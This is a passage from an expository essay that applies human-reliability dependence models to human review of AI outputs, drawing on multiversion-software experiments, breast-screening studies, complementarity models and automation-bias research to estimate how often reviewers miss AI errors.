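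Yang and Park's method of counting is more useful than their results. They call the analysis preliminary and acknowledge the small number of pairs and the assumed $k$. They still conclude that dependence varies too much between pairs for a single level to represent it. That may be true, but with so few failures, chance alone could produce much of the variation. The students were also carrying out successive actions of their own, so the experiment does not test how well one person checks another.

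### Complete dependence and maximum overlap

More data would not settle every objection, because some critics think the equations themselves are wrong. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, point out that complete dependence in THERP can exceed the largest overlap that probability theory allows. In their example, event A has a probability of 0.7 and event B a probability of 0.04. Even if B happens only when A does, it can accompany at most 0.04 / 0.7, or 5.7%, of A's occurrences, but complete dependence in THERP would make this 100%.

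Their comparison of the two approaches mistakenly sets conditional probabilities against joint ones. The range they give from probability theory, 0 to 0.057, is conditional, while the range they give from THERP, 0.028 to 0.7, is joint. Converted to conditional probabilities, the THERP range is 0.04 to 1. The two ranges still differ, so the objection still holds.

Whether the objection holds depends on what $k$ means. Herberger and Boring treat 0.04 as the overall probability of B, but in THERP $k$ is the unaided error rate. If an earlier failure makes the later one more likely, the later task's overall error rate can rise above $k$, and the conditional error rate can then reach 100% without breaking the laws of probability. In AI review, the objection therefore holds when the AI and the reviewer err together only because they find the same cases difficult, since their joint errors can't outnumber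 the errors the reviewer makes alone. It doesn't hold when the AI's recommendation influences the reviewer, because joint errors can then exceed that number.

The limit also has no effect when the reviewer makes at least as many errors as the AI system, which is true of the reviewer with an unaided error rate of 10%. Swain and Guttmann expected that the two error rates in a dependence problem would usually be equal or differ by less than a factor of three, though they thought the equations were also valid for larger differences.

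Herberger and Boring propose measuring dependence against the largest possible overlap between the two sets of errors, instead of against certain failure. High, intermediate and low dependence would lie a half, a quarter and an eighth of the way from independence to that maximum. For the reviewer with an error rate of 1%, high dependence would let about 53 AI errors through instead of 253. The correction is sensible if the reviewer works without seeing the AI output. If the reviewer does see it, the correction wrongly excludes any additional errors that seeing it might cause. Herberger and Boring offer no data for their fractions either.

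### Do earlier errors cause later ones?

Boring (2015), in *A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events*, argues that errors cluster because the same conditions, such as stress or a heavy workload, affect several tasks in a row, not because one error makes the next more likely, as most methods of human reliability analysis assume. Stress takes time to build up after something goes wrong, and it can persist after the problem is over. One condition can also worsen another, as when a complicated task adds to an operator's stress. An operator may therefore be likely to make a mistake even after making none so far.

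Swain and Guttmann had already accepted much of this. They wrote that, in one sense, almost all dependence between human actions is common cause, because a mistake usually affects the next task only through the person's reaction to it. Boring notes that the handbook also has an appendix with equations for shared conditions, but that most analysts use the five levels. He also says that applying the levels between whole failure events, as SPAR-H does, departs from their original purpose, but he does not claim this invalidates the results.

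*Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) includes both explanations in one model. Sometimes the first failure is evidence of a shared problem but does not itself affect the next task. For example, operators who fail a task because the procedure is confusing are more likely to fail another task that uses the same procedure. In other cases the first failure makes conditions worse, for instance by leaving less time for the next task.

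Shared conditions alone can produce considerable dependence. Suppose that 10% of loan files lack an important record. On these files, a credit model is wrong 32% of the time, and a loan officer who hasn't seen its output is wrong 55% of the time. On complete files, the rates are 2% and 5%. The model is then wrong in 5% of all cases and the officer in 10%, as in the running example, and within each type of file their errors are independent. But 64% of the model's errors occur on incomplete files, so the officer is wrong in 37% of the cases the model gets wrong. The degree of dependence is 30%, even though neither has influenced the other.

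Boring's explanation fits this example well, but it doesn't fit cases where the AI tool's error helps cause the reviewer's. In the data that Campagner and colleagues analysed, for example, some endoscopists gave up a correct answer after seeing a wrong recommendation.

### Evidence from people who check people

Hospitals offer a more direct test of checking, because many require a second nurse to check high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. Koyama and colleagues reviewed the research in 2020 and found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer medication errors than single-checking. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review with the same conclusion, and adds that most comparative studies either did not define independent double-checking or did not investigate whether staff followed it.

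In an independent check, the second nurse verifies the drug and dose without hearing what the first nurse expects. In a primed check, the first nurse says what to expect, for example by asking the second to confirm that a syringe contains 5 mg of morphine. The second nurse then tends to see what the first one described. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, warns that a record of a completed double-check does not show that the check was independent.

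Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving medicines to children in hospital. Human Reliability, a consultancy, summarises their results in *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*. Nurses followed the rules on mandatory double-checks more than 90% of the time, but truly independent checks took place in only 1% of administrations. Mandatory double-checking was not significantly associated with errors. When nurses chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it, there were slightly but significantly fewer errors. Human Reliability used an AI model to help summarise the research, and an earlier version of its article cited a paper that the model had invented, so the details deserve some caution.

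If the summary is accurate, the study provides very little evidence about independent checks, because hardly any took place. It suggests that the checks such a rule produces in practice add little protection. The better result for voluntary checks is hard to interpret, since nurses who ask for a check when none is required may be more careful in other ways, or may ask when something already seems wrong.

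Other hospital studies don't settle the matter:

- *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses checked the wrong step and passed it, and in the other 15 their check did not cover it. This is not a miss rate of 100% unless the researchers also counted any errors that nurses caught.
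- *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses* credits double-checking with a 30% lower risk of omitted doses. Nurses double-checked 260 prescriptions, and 11 of these had omissions.
- *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units. Those that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as those that checked all drugs. But units with no second check did not differ significantly from units that checked everything. Perhaps units that notice more errors are more likely to introduce targeted checks.

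Outside healthcare, the evidence is just as thin. Human Reliability reports that a 2023 review by McMullan and colleagues found only nine quantitative studies, and no evidence that two people detect errors better than one. In three studies of chemical manufacturing tasks, people working in pairs checked automated systems less and detected fewer system failures than people working alone. Most of the nine studies were small and used students, but the results are a reason to doubt that a second reviewer of an AI system will help much if the two reviewers work together.

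Watson and Sides (2018) describe in *Check Mate* how checks went wrong at a UK nuclear licensee, a company licensed to operate a nuclear site. Their consultancy helped to review safety there after the company's records showed frequent human failures in checking. Staff had different ideas of what the various checks required. Two-person checks had become a superficial routine, which also made operators take independent verification less seriously. Some people relied on a colleague to spot errors, while others hesitated to challenge someone of higher rank or hurried because they felt short of time.

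The nuclear industry distinguishes independent verification from peer checking. In independent verification, someone confirms the state of equipment at a different time and place from the person who changed it. In a peer check, two people work side by side to prevent a mistake. Watson and Sides give the example of two operators who must confirm that it is safe to move hazardous material. If one does the check while the other watches, the procedure will still have two signatures, but the second adds much less than a separate check would. Watson and Sides explain how checks lose their independence, but they report no error rates, so they don't show how often this happens.

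None of this research provides a reliable estimate of how often a checker misses an error that someone else has made, so it can't show whether 5%, 15% or 50% is the right degree of dependence for any particular check. Even a good comparison of single and double checks would not be enough, because if two people do no better than one, the second may be missing nearly all of the first person's errors, or the first may be less careful because a check will follow. THERP's dependence equations describe only the second person's errors.

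### When the first party is an AI system

The general formula applies to AI review as well as to nuclear plants, because it doesn't depend on who or what made the first error. Yang and Park's method of counting also works for AI review, and there should be far more errors to count. They had between one and five earlier failures for each pair of actions in their table, while the AI system in the running example makes 500 errors. If someone has established the right answers and a reviewer misses 275 of these errors, the 95% confidence interval for the conditional error rate is only about 51% to 59%.

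The case for carrying over the fractions themselves is much weaker. Swain and Guttmann chose them for nuclear operators, whose error rates are usually 1% or less. Their guideline that dependence increases when two people have similar status and training is hard to apply to software. A medical AI system trained on doctors' diagnoses may share the doctors' blind spots without resembling them in any other way. Some of the conditions that Boring describes, such as shared tiredness or stress, don't apply to a reviewer and an AI system, but both can lack the same record or rely on the same misleading image.

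An AI system also won't become careless because a person will check its work, but the people responsible for it might, for example by accepting a less accurate system because they expect a reviewer to catch its mistakes. A degree of dependence doesn't measure that effect, so an organisation would have to look for it in the AI system's own error rate.

The research on primed checks is probably the most relevant to AI review, because a reviewer who sees a recommendation before judging the case is doing a primed check. But nurses also respond to their colleague, whom they may trust, outrank or not want to delay. Software has no rank and takes no offence, which could make reviewers more willing to disagree with it. But reviewers may also find software more authoritative than a colleague, or see it get so many cases right that they stop looking closely. We can't determine from studies of nurses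 which of these effects is stronger.

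## Do people and AI systems err on the same cases when neither sees the other's answer?

A reviewer who judges each case before seeing the AI recommendation will still share more errors with the AI system than expected by chance if the same cases are hard for both. Software engineers worked out the size of this effect in the 1980s, when aircraft makers and railways were starting to run two separately written programs side by side, hoping that the two would not fail at the same time.

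### How shared difficulty raises the joint error rate

Let $\alpha(x)$ be the AI system's error rate on cases of kind $x$, and $\beta(x)$ the reviewer's. Neither has seen the other's answer, so suppose their errors are independent within each kind of case. Both are then wrong on a share $\alpha(x)\beta(x)$ of those cases.

Averaged over all cases, $\alpha$ gives the AI system's overall error rate $p$, and $\beta$ gives the reviewer's unaided error rate $k$. Write $\alpha(x) = p + u(x)$ and $\beta(x) = k + v(x)$, where $u$ and $v$ measure how much harder than average a kind of case is for each of them. The product is $pk + pv + ku + uv$. Since $u$ and $v$ average to zero, the two middle terms vanish in the average, which leaves:

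$$P(A \text{ and } R) = p \times k + \text{Cov}(\alpha, \beta)$$

The covariance is the average of $uv$. It is positive when cases that are hard for the AI system tend to be hard for the reviewer too, and negative when they tend to be easy for the reviewer. It is zero if all cases are equally hard for the AI system or all are equally hard for the reviewer.

In the running example, suppose that 10% of the cases are hard for both:

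| | Cases | AI error rate | Reviewer's error rate | AI errors | Reviewer's errors | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 1% | 6% | 90 | 540 | 5 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 41% | 46% | 410 | 460 | 189 |
| All | 10,000 | 5% | 10% | 500 | 1,000 | 194 |

Both error rates are 4 percentage points below average on the 90% of cases that are ordinary and 36 points above average on the 10% that are hard. The covariance is therefore 0.9 × 0.04² + 0.1 × 0.36² = 0.0144, which adds 144 joint errors per 10,000 cases to the 50 expected under independence. The conditional error rate is 39% and the degree of dependence is 32%, about midway between THERP's moderate and high levels. The same formula gives the 30% degree of dependence for the loan files with a missing record.

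When the same cases are hard for both the reviewer and the AI system, their agreement is also weaker evidence that the answer is right. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 8,600 cases and be wrong in 0.6% of them. Here they agree on 8,888 and are wrong in 2.2%. An organisation that looks for mistakes only where the two disagree will miss all of these errors.

A second reviewer with the same error rates, working separately, would miss 87 of the 194 remaining errors, or 45%. This reviewer is wrong in only 10% of cases overall, but nearly all the remaining errors are on hard cases. Improving the AI system can also increase the share of its errors that a reviewer misses. If its developers eliminated all its errors on ordinary cases, it would make 410 errors instead of 500, but the first reviewer would miss 46% of them instead of 39%.

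The result goes back to *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software subject to coincident errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), which considers programs that similar teams write to the same specification. The same inputs are hard for all the programs, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same function and the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative. The programs will therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, unless every input is equally hard.

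*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different development methods, according to the survey *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014). Different methods can make different inputs hard, so the covariance can be negative. Suppose the AI system and the reviewer each find 1,000 cases hard, with no case hard for both. With the error rates from the table, they would both be wrong in 34 cases, fewer than the 50 expected if their errors were independent.

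An AI system and a person reach their answers in very different ways, so we might hope that the covariance of their errors is small or negative, but only measurements can show whether it is.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence used computer programs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

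Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed.

The overlap in failures varied greatly between pairs of programs. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together on 325 tests, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent. The Virginia program failed on 0.23% of all tests but on 35% of those that the California program failed. Another pair failed together on 15 tests, close to the 11 expected by chance.

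About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. The faults they describe as unique to one program were slips, such as using the wrong index for an array, while the shared faults were misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles works as well as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero. The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes slips more easily than misunderstandings.

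Knight and Leveson stress that their result concerns a single application, and that several programs may still be better than one. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated their analysis on 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using different agents, models and programming languages. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together on 429, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. The excess is smaller than Knight and Leveson found, but it shows that using different models and tools does not guarantee independent errors.

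Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail. AI systems and their reviewers make mistakes far more often, so it is feasible to count the mistakes they share.

### Missed cancers in breast screening

Breast screening offers some of the best counts of shared errors, because researchers can run an AI system on old mammograms that radiologists read without it, then use later diagnoses to see which cancers each missed.

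In the largest of these comparisons, *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023) studied 249,402 Danish screenings with up to two years of follow-up. They set the AI system's threshold so that it would find as many cancers as the first of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. Of 2,033 cancers, these first readers found 1,291 and the AI system 1,292, but they disagreed on 23% of the cancers. These figures imply that about 508 were missed by both.

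Two smaller studies give complete counts. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers Korean breast cancer survivors who later developed cancer in the other breast. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* uses cancers recorded in a national registry within a year of screening.

| | Cancers | AI missed | Radiologists missed | Both missed | Expected if independent | Degree of dependence |
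|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kühl and colleagues | 2,033 | 741 | 742 | about 508 | 270 | about 50% |
| *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer* | 454 | 183 | 211 | 145 | 85 | 61% |
| *Screening mammography performance* | 143 | 47 | 43 | 26 | 14 | 36% |

In all three, the number of cancers missed by both the radiologists and the AI system was nearly twice what it would be if their errors were independent. The degree of dependence is at least as high as in the running example, although no radiologist had seen the AI output. It was also 32% for the endoscopists who diagnosed colorectal lesions before seeing the AI tool's answer. These figures cover only missed cancers, so the overlap in false alarms could be quite different.

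The Danish data also show how differences in difficulty produce the excess. The radiologist missed 15% of the cancers found through screening, and the AI system missed 21%. Of the interval cancers, which are found between screenings, the radiologist missed 93% and the AI system missed 77%. If their errors were independent within each group, about 449 cancers would be missed by both. Splitting the cancers into these two groups therefore accounts for about three quarters of the excess over 270. However, this overstates how well difficulty explains the overlap, because a cancer counts as found through screening only if radiologists recalled the woman.

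That is one example of a wider problem with the reference standard, the record of which women really had cancer. If the AI system flagged a woman whom the radiologists had cleared, nobody examined her further at the time, so some correct AI warnings may count as false alarms. The record also omits cancers that both the radiologists and the AI system missed and that did not surface within two years. When Kühl and colleagues included cancers diagnosed at the next screening or several years later, the radiologists' detection rate fell from 64% to 32% and the AI system's from 64% to 36%. Some of those added cancers were probably not yet present at the original screening.

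A study with a shorter follow-up can miss most of the overlap. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system alongside two radiologists who could not see its output during their first reading. Of 115 cancers, the AI system missed 13 and the average radiologist missed about 28. Both missed only four or five, not much above the three expected by chance. But the study counted a cancer only if the AI system or one of the two radiologists had spotted it, so it left out any cancers that all three missed, which are the clearest evidence of dependence.

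AI systems may still share fewer errors with a radiologist than a second radiologist would. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, followed women at two British screening centres for 39 months. Two human readers together flagged 55.7% of the 723 cancers, while one human reader and an AI tool flagged 65.4%. Almost all the improvement came from cancers diagnosed later. For those found at the next screening round, the share flagged rose from 13% to 34%.

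Less overlap explains only some of the extra detections. The AI tool also raised more false alarms, and anyone who flags more women will find more cancers. The human readers may also have influenced each other. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) note in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study of five screening services, that the second reader could see the first reader's decision at four of the services. Most of the gain disappeared when pairs of human readers settled the disputed cases, because they overruled many of the AI tool's correct warnings.

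### Which causes of error are shared?

The most obvious reason for people and AI to err on the same case is that the image doesn't show the problem. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and, even in retrospect, saw no sign of cancer in 69% of cases. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, which used three-dimensional mammograms, the figure was 41% of 46 cancers.

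But an image in which a radiologist sees no sign of cancer may still contain information an AI system can use. Kelly and colleagues found that their AI system flagged 25% of interval cancers. It may have flagged some of these by chance, since it marked the exact lesion in only 58% of them and flagged about 6.5% of all women screened. It missed the other 75%, as the radiologists had.

Training labels made by clinicians are another cause of shared errors. If radiologists overlooked a type of tumour in the training images, the AI system learns to treat such images as normal. If the same radiologists also labelled the test images, the error doesn't show up in the evaluation, because the AI system and the reviewer both seem to be right. High measured accuracy and low measured overlap in errors are therefore weak evidence when clinicians' opinions are the reference standard.

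Developers can reduce this problem by using outcomes as labels. The system that Lehnen and colleagues tested had been trained on more than 10,000 biopsy-confirmed cancers, and on earlier images in which radiologists had missed a cancer. Biopsy results still depend partly on clinicians' judgement, because clinicians order a biopsy only when they are suspicious enough. Similarly, a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan, so a credit model trained on repayments has little data on the people whom loan officers used to turn down.

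When neither the person nor the AI system has a relevant record, such as the debt that a lender did not report, both can err on the same case. When only one of them has the record, their errors overlap less. In the Danish study, the AI system had no clinical information or earlier mammograms. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI system recalled fewer women than the first human reader did at first screenings (7.1% against 11.8%), but more at later screenings. Earlier images may explain part of this pattern, since there are usually none to compare with at a first screening.

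Other causes affect mainly one side:

- **Type of tumour.** Lehnen and colleagues' AI system found 13 of 14 invasive lobular cancers, while the average radiologist found 7. But 4 of the 13 cancers it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type.
- **Size.** *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* looked at 26 cancers that only one side had missed. The median size was 9 mm for those the AI missed and 21 mm for those that people missed.
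- **Equipment.** In Kelly and colleagues' study, the AI system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model from one manufacturer, compared with 6.3% on the older model.

Another difference is that tiredness and lapses of attention affect only the person. Because of these differences, the overlap in errors is far from complete, and it can change when a hospital buys a new scanner or the developer retrains the model, even if the person's and the AI system's overall error rates stay the same.

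### Language models and the conditions for complementing each other

Researchers on human-AI teams usually ask whether a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone, which they call *complementarity*. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers and colleagues (2022) proposed a statistical model that combines a person's and an AI model's classifications according to how confident each is. They used it to derive conditions under which a person and an AI model outperform a group of people or a group of models. A mixed pair has an advantage if cases that are hard for one person tend to be hard for other people, and cases that are hard for one model tend to be hard for other models.

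Steyvers and colleagues assumed that the accuracies and correlations in their model were known. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, dropped part of this assumption. In their model, a person estimates some quantity, such as the effect of an experiment, and sees an AI estimate. The person knows their own accuracy and how the two sets of estimates compare, but not how closely the AI estimates follow the truth. Byun and Wilder show that using the AI estimate is guaranteed to help only if:

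$$\gamma < \delta \, (1 - r^2)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, $\delta$ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI estimate and the truth, and $r$ is the correlation between the person's own estimates and the truth. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any AI estimate that is at least somewhat informative meets the condition. If they are positively correlated, the condition is stricter for more accurate people. For someone whose estimates explain 80% of the variation in the truth, $\gamma$ has to be less than a fifth of $\delta$. When the errors overlap too much to meet the condition, a benefit is no longer guaranteed, but a person who knew exactly how accurate the AI was could still benefit from almost any new information it provided.

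Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation for OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. It was 0.22 when people and models predicted the results of 43 social science experiments, and 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events.

The ForecastBench figure probably overstates how alike people and language models think. Two forecasters who both answer 50% on an unpredictable event will have identical errors, however they reached that number. The human forecasts also had a mean squared error of 0.51, about twice the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions, so something unusual about the data may have affected both sides' errors. Shi and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.41 between human committees and AI models on safety-relevant questions, which seems a better guide. In their data, the committees' degree of dependence on Sonnet's errors was about 41%, higher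 than in the running example.

Telling the model to think differently from people helped only a little. A prompt that asked for contrarian reasoning lowered the correlation on ForecastBench to 0.50, but combining the forecasts was hardly better than using the human forecasts alone. On the social science experiments, the same prompt made the correlation negative (−0.34) and the model's own predictions less accurate, yet the combined error fell from 0.0051 to 0.0049. Combined predictions can therefore be more accurate even when the AI system's own predictions are less so, though the gain here was very small.

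Campagner and colleagues assume, more optimistically, that people's and AI systems' errors are independent among patients who have the condition and among those who don't. They justify this by supposing that neither side has seen the other's answer. The breast-screening counts show that this isn't enough to make errors independent, because the counts include only women with cancer and the errors still overlap. But their main theorem about complementarity doesn't need the assumption.

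The theorem requires each side to be right in most of the disagreements where its answer is the one used. When the AI system is more accurate than the person, it meets this condition whenever the person does, so only the person's side needs checking. The AI system was more accurate than the clinicians in all four clinical datasets where the combination failed to beat both sides.

The condition is harder to meet when the same cases are hard for both the reviewer and the AI system. With independent errors, the reviewer in the running example would be right in 450 of 1,400 disagreements, or 32%. With the hard cases included, the reviewer is right in 306 of 1,112, or 28%. To improve on the AI system, the reviewer has to keep their own answer mainly in those 306 cases and accept the AI system's answer in most of the other 806.

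## Why do reviewers accept a wrong recommendation?

Some of the endoscopists diagnosing colorectal lesions gave up a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI tool's wrong one. Psychologists have several explanations for such mistakes. Most of the experiments that help distinguish between these explanations used simulated cockpits and control rooms.

### The recommendation as a shortcut

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, the psychologists who introduced the term automation bias in the 1990s, thought that people use automated recommendations as a shortcut, in place of searching for evidence and weighing it.

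*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task. They steered with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges, and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events. The experimenters told them that the aid was imperfect but the map and gauges were always right.

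The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%), which corresponds to a degree of dependence of about 39%. The events were equally hard for both groups, so shared difficulty can't explain the gap. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that contradicted the map or gauges, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average.

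After the experiment, the students estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time. The true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid doesn't explain why they followed its wrong instructions. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints followed more of the wrong instructions (the correlation was 0.66). But they reported this feeling after the experiment, so those who had relied on the aid most may just have been describing what they did.

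The aid still helped overall. Students responded correctly to 88.7 of 100 events with it and 83.7 without it. However, a student who followed every prompt would have scored 88. Students with the aid responded correctly to 5.6 of the 12 events where it failed, but got about 5 of the other 88 wrong, so their own monitoring added almost nothing to the aid's accuracy.

### Less attention after long reliable service

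*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) argues that automation bias depends largely on attention and links it to complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. In the studies reviewed, complacency occurred when other tasks competed for people's attention, and it affected experts as well as beginners.

Reviewers could pay less attention to an AI system after it has been reliable for a long time. If the system is right in 95% of cases, a reviewer who checks every recommendation will find no error 19 times out of 20, and each uneventful check makes the next one seem less necessary. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, an overview of automation bias for nuclear safety reviewers, Stein (2026) warns that a 95% accurate aid may cause its most serious failures after users have learned that checking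 is usually unnecessary.

One experiment did not find that reviewers are more likely to accept a wrong recommendation after a longer run of correct ones, although the idea is plausible. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, asked 88 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a part failed, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, which the students could check by opening a few readings. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Six of the 44 students who had previously received 5 correct diagnoses accepted it, as did five of the 44 who had received 20.

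Seeing the aid fail earlier made more difference. Of the 44 students who had seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the start, two accepted its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure checked 97% of the necessary readings from then on, while the others checked 92%.

The evidence for this difference is borderline because there were only 11 errors in total (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.05). The experiment also doesn't rule out learned carelessness. It included only twenty correct diagnoses over two hours, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months and years.

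### Failing to look, to notice or to believe

A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation may not have looked at the evidence, may have looked without taking it in, or may have understood it and trusted the recommendation more. To find out which, Manzey and colleagues recorded which readings each student opened during a simulation. They stopped the simulation right after the final decision and asked the students what the readings had shown.

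Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. Another four had opened them all but couldn't report them correctly. Three of these four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was much too low. Only one student knew the readings contradicted the aid's diagnosis and accepted it anyway.

In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, 11 of the 18 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened every necessary reading. Students who caught the error had spent much longer than usual on the contradictory readings, while those who missed it had not. A log showing that a reviewer opened every document is therefore weak evidence that they checked the case.

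These results suggest that inattention causes most such errors and that people rarely dismiss evidence they have understood. But the readings in this simulation clearly contradicted the aid, which scans and loan files seldom do. When the evidence is ambiguous, a reviewer can study it carefully and still be swayed by the recommendation. This seems to better explain why the endoscopists changed their diagnosis after first getting it right.

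Researchers have proposed many conditions that might make automation bias more likely. In a 2012 systematic review, Goddard and colleagues listed inexperience, overconfidence, workload, trust and interface design. It is still unclear whether such factors consistently contribute, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), which describes the evidence as inconclusive. Some studies find that time pressure makes people rely more on automation, and others find the opposite.

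### Anchoring on a number

When the recommendation is a number, a reviewer can examine the evidence properly and still end up too close to the AI system's value. Researchers often measure its pull as the *weight of advice*:

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

Here $I$ is the person's initial estimate, $A$ is the advice and $F$ is the final estimate. The loan officer who raised the credit limit from $6,000 to $10,000 after seeing a recommendation of $12,000 gave the advice a weight of 67%.

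Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI estimate influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own first estimates did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues take this as confirmation of anchoring bias, but anyone who uses advice moves towards it. To confirm the bias, the experiment would have to show that the experts moved too far.

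How far they should move depends on how accurate each side is. If neither side systematically over- or underestimates and their errors are independent, the final estimate is most accurate when the weight on the AI system's value is:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

If the reviewer's and the AI system's errors are typically the same size, the best weight on the AI system's estimate is 50%. If the AI system's errors are half as large and uncorrelated with the reviewer's, the best weight is 80%. If the correlation is instead 0.5, it is 100%, because the reviewer's estimate no longer adds anything. Weighting the two estimates almost equally could therefore give the AI system's too much weight, too little or about the right amount.

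When Tversky and Kahneman introduced the idea of anchoring in 1974, they showed people irrelevant numbers. These deserved no weight, so any movement towards them was a mistake. Anchoring is much harder to show with a recommendation that contains useful information, because some movement towards it is justified.

### The cost of disagreeing

Reviewers may also accept a recommendation they doubt because disagreeing takes more work and exposes them to more blame. Suppose a loan officer can accept the credit model's recommendation with one click but has to write a justification to override it. If the officer approves a loan against the model's recommendation and the borrower defaults, the officer can't blame the model, as they could have if they had followed its recommendation.

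Let $q$ be the probability that the officer's answer is right when it differs from the model's. Let $B_o$ be the blame for a wrong override, $B_a$ the blame for accepting a wrong recommendation, and $c$ the effort of writing the justification. An officer who wants to minimise blame and effort will override only if:

$$q > \frac{B_o + c}{B_o + B_a}$$

If wrong overrides and wrong acceptances bring equal blame and overriding requires no paperwork, the officer overrides a recommendation when it is more than 50% likely to be wrong. This threshold is also best for accuracy if both kinds of error matter equally. If a wrong override brings twice as much blame as a wrong acceptance, the threshold rises to 67%. If the paperwork is also half as unpleasant as the blame for a wrong acceptance, it rises to 83%. The officer then accepts many recommendations that are probably wrong, however carefully they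 have read the file.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of omission and commission, while having to comply with procedures did not reduce errors in the same way. These experiments suggest that responsibility matters, but they don't test what happens when reviewers must justify overrides but not acceptances. Incentives can also encourage overrides. For example, a radiologist who expects to be blamed for a missed tumour has good reason to overrule an AI system that finds nothing.

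### When deference is rational

A sensible policy can also lead a reviewer to accept a wrong recommendation, although doing so is a failure in all these explanations. Suppose that each case in the running example with independent errors has only two possible answers. The reviewer and the AI system then disagree in 1,400 cases, and the AI system is right in 950 of them (68%).

A reviewer who knows only the average accuracies cannot tell which disagreements they are right about, and their own answer is right in only 32% of them. The reviewer should therefore always defer to the AI system, but will then catch none of its 500 errors.

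Review helps only if the reviewer can tell in which cases their own judgement is better. Let $h$ be the share of the 450 cases in which the reviewer is right and stands firm, and $g$ the share of the 950 in which the reviewer is wrong and stands firm. The number of errors is then:

$$500 - 450h + 950g$$

The total number of errors falls below 500, the number without review, only if $h$ is more than 2.1 times $g$. Whatever makes the reviewer stand firm, such as a clear finding on the scan or a document the AI system lacked, has to be more than twice as common when the reviewer is right as when they are wrong. A reviewer who stands firm in 80% of the 450 cases where they are right and 10% of the 950 where they are wrong corrects 360 errors and adds 95, leaving 235. If they stand firm in 40% of the 950 instead, they add 380 errors, and the total rises to 520, which is more than with no review.

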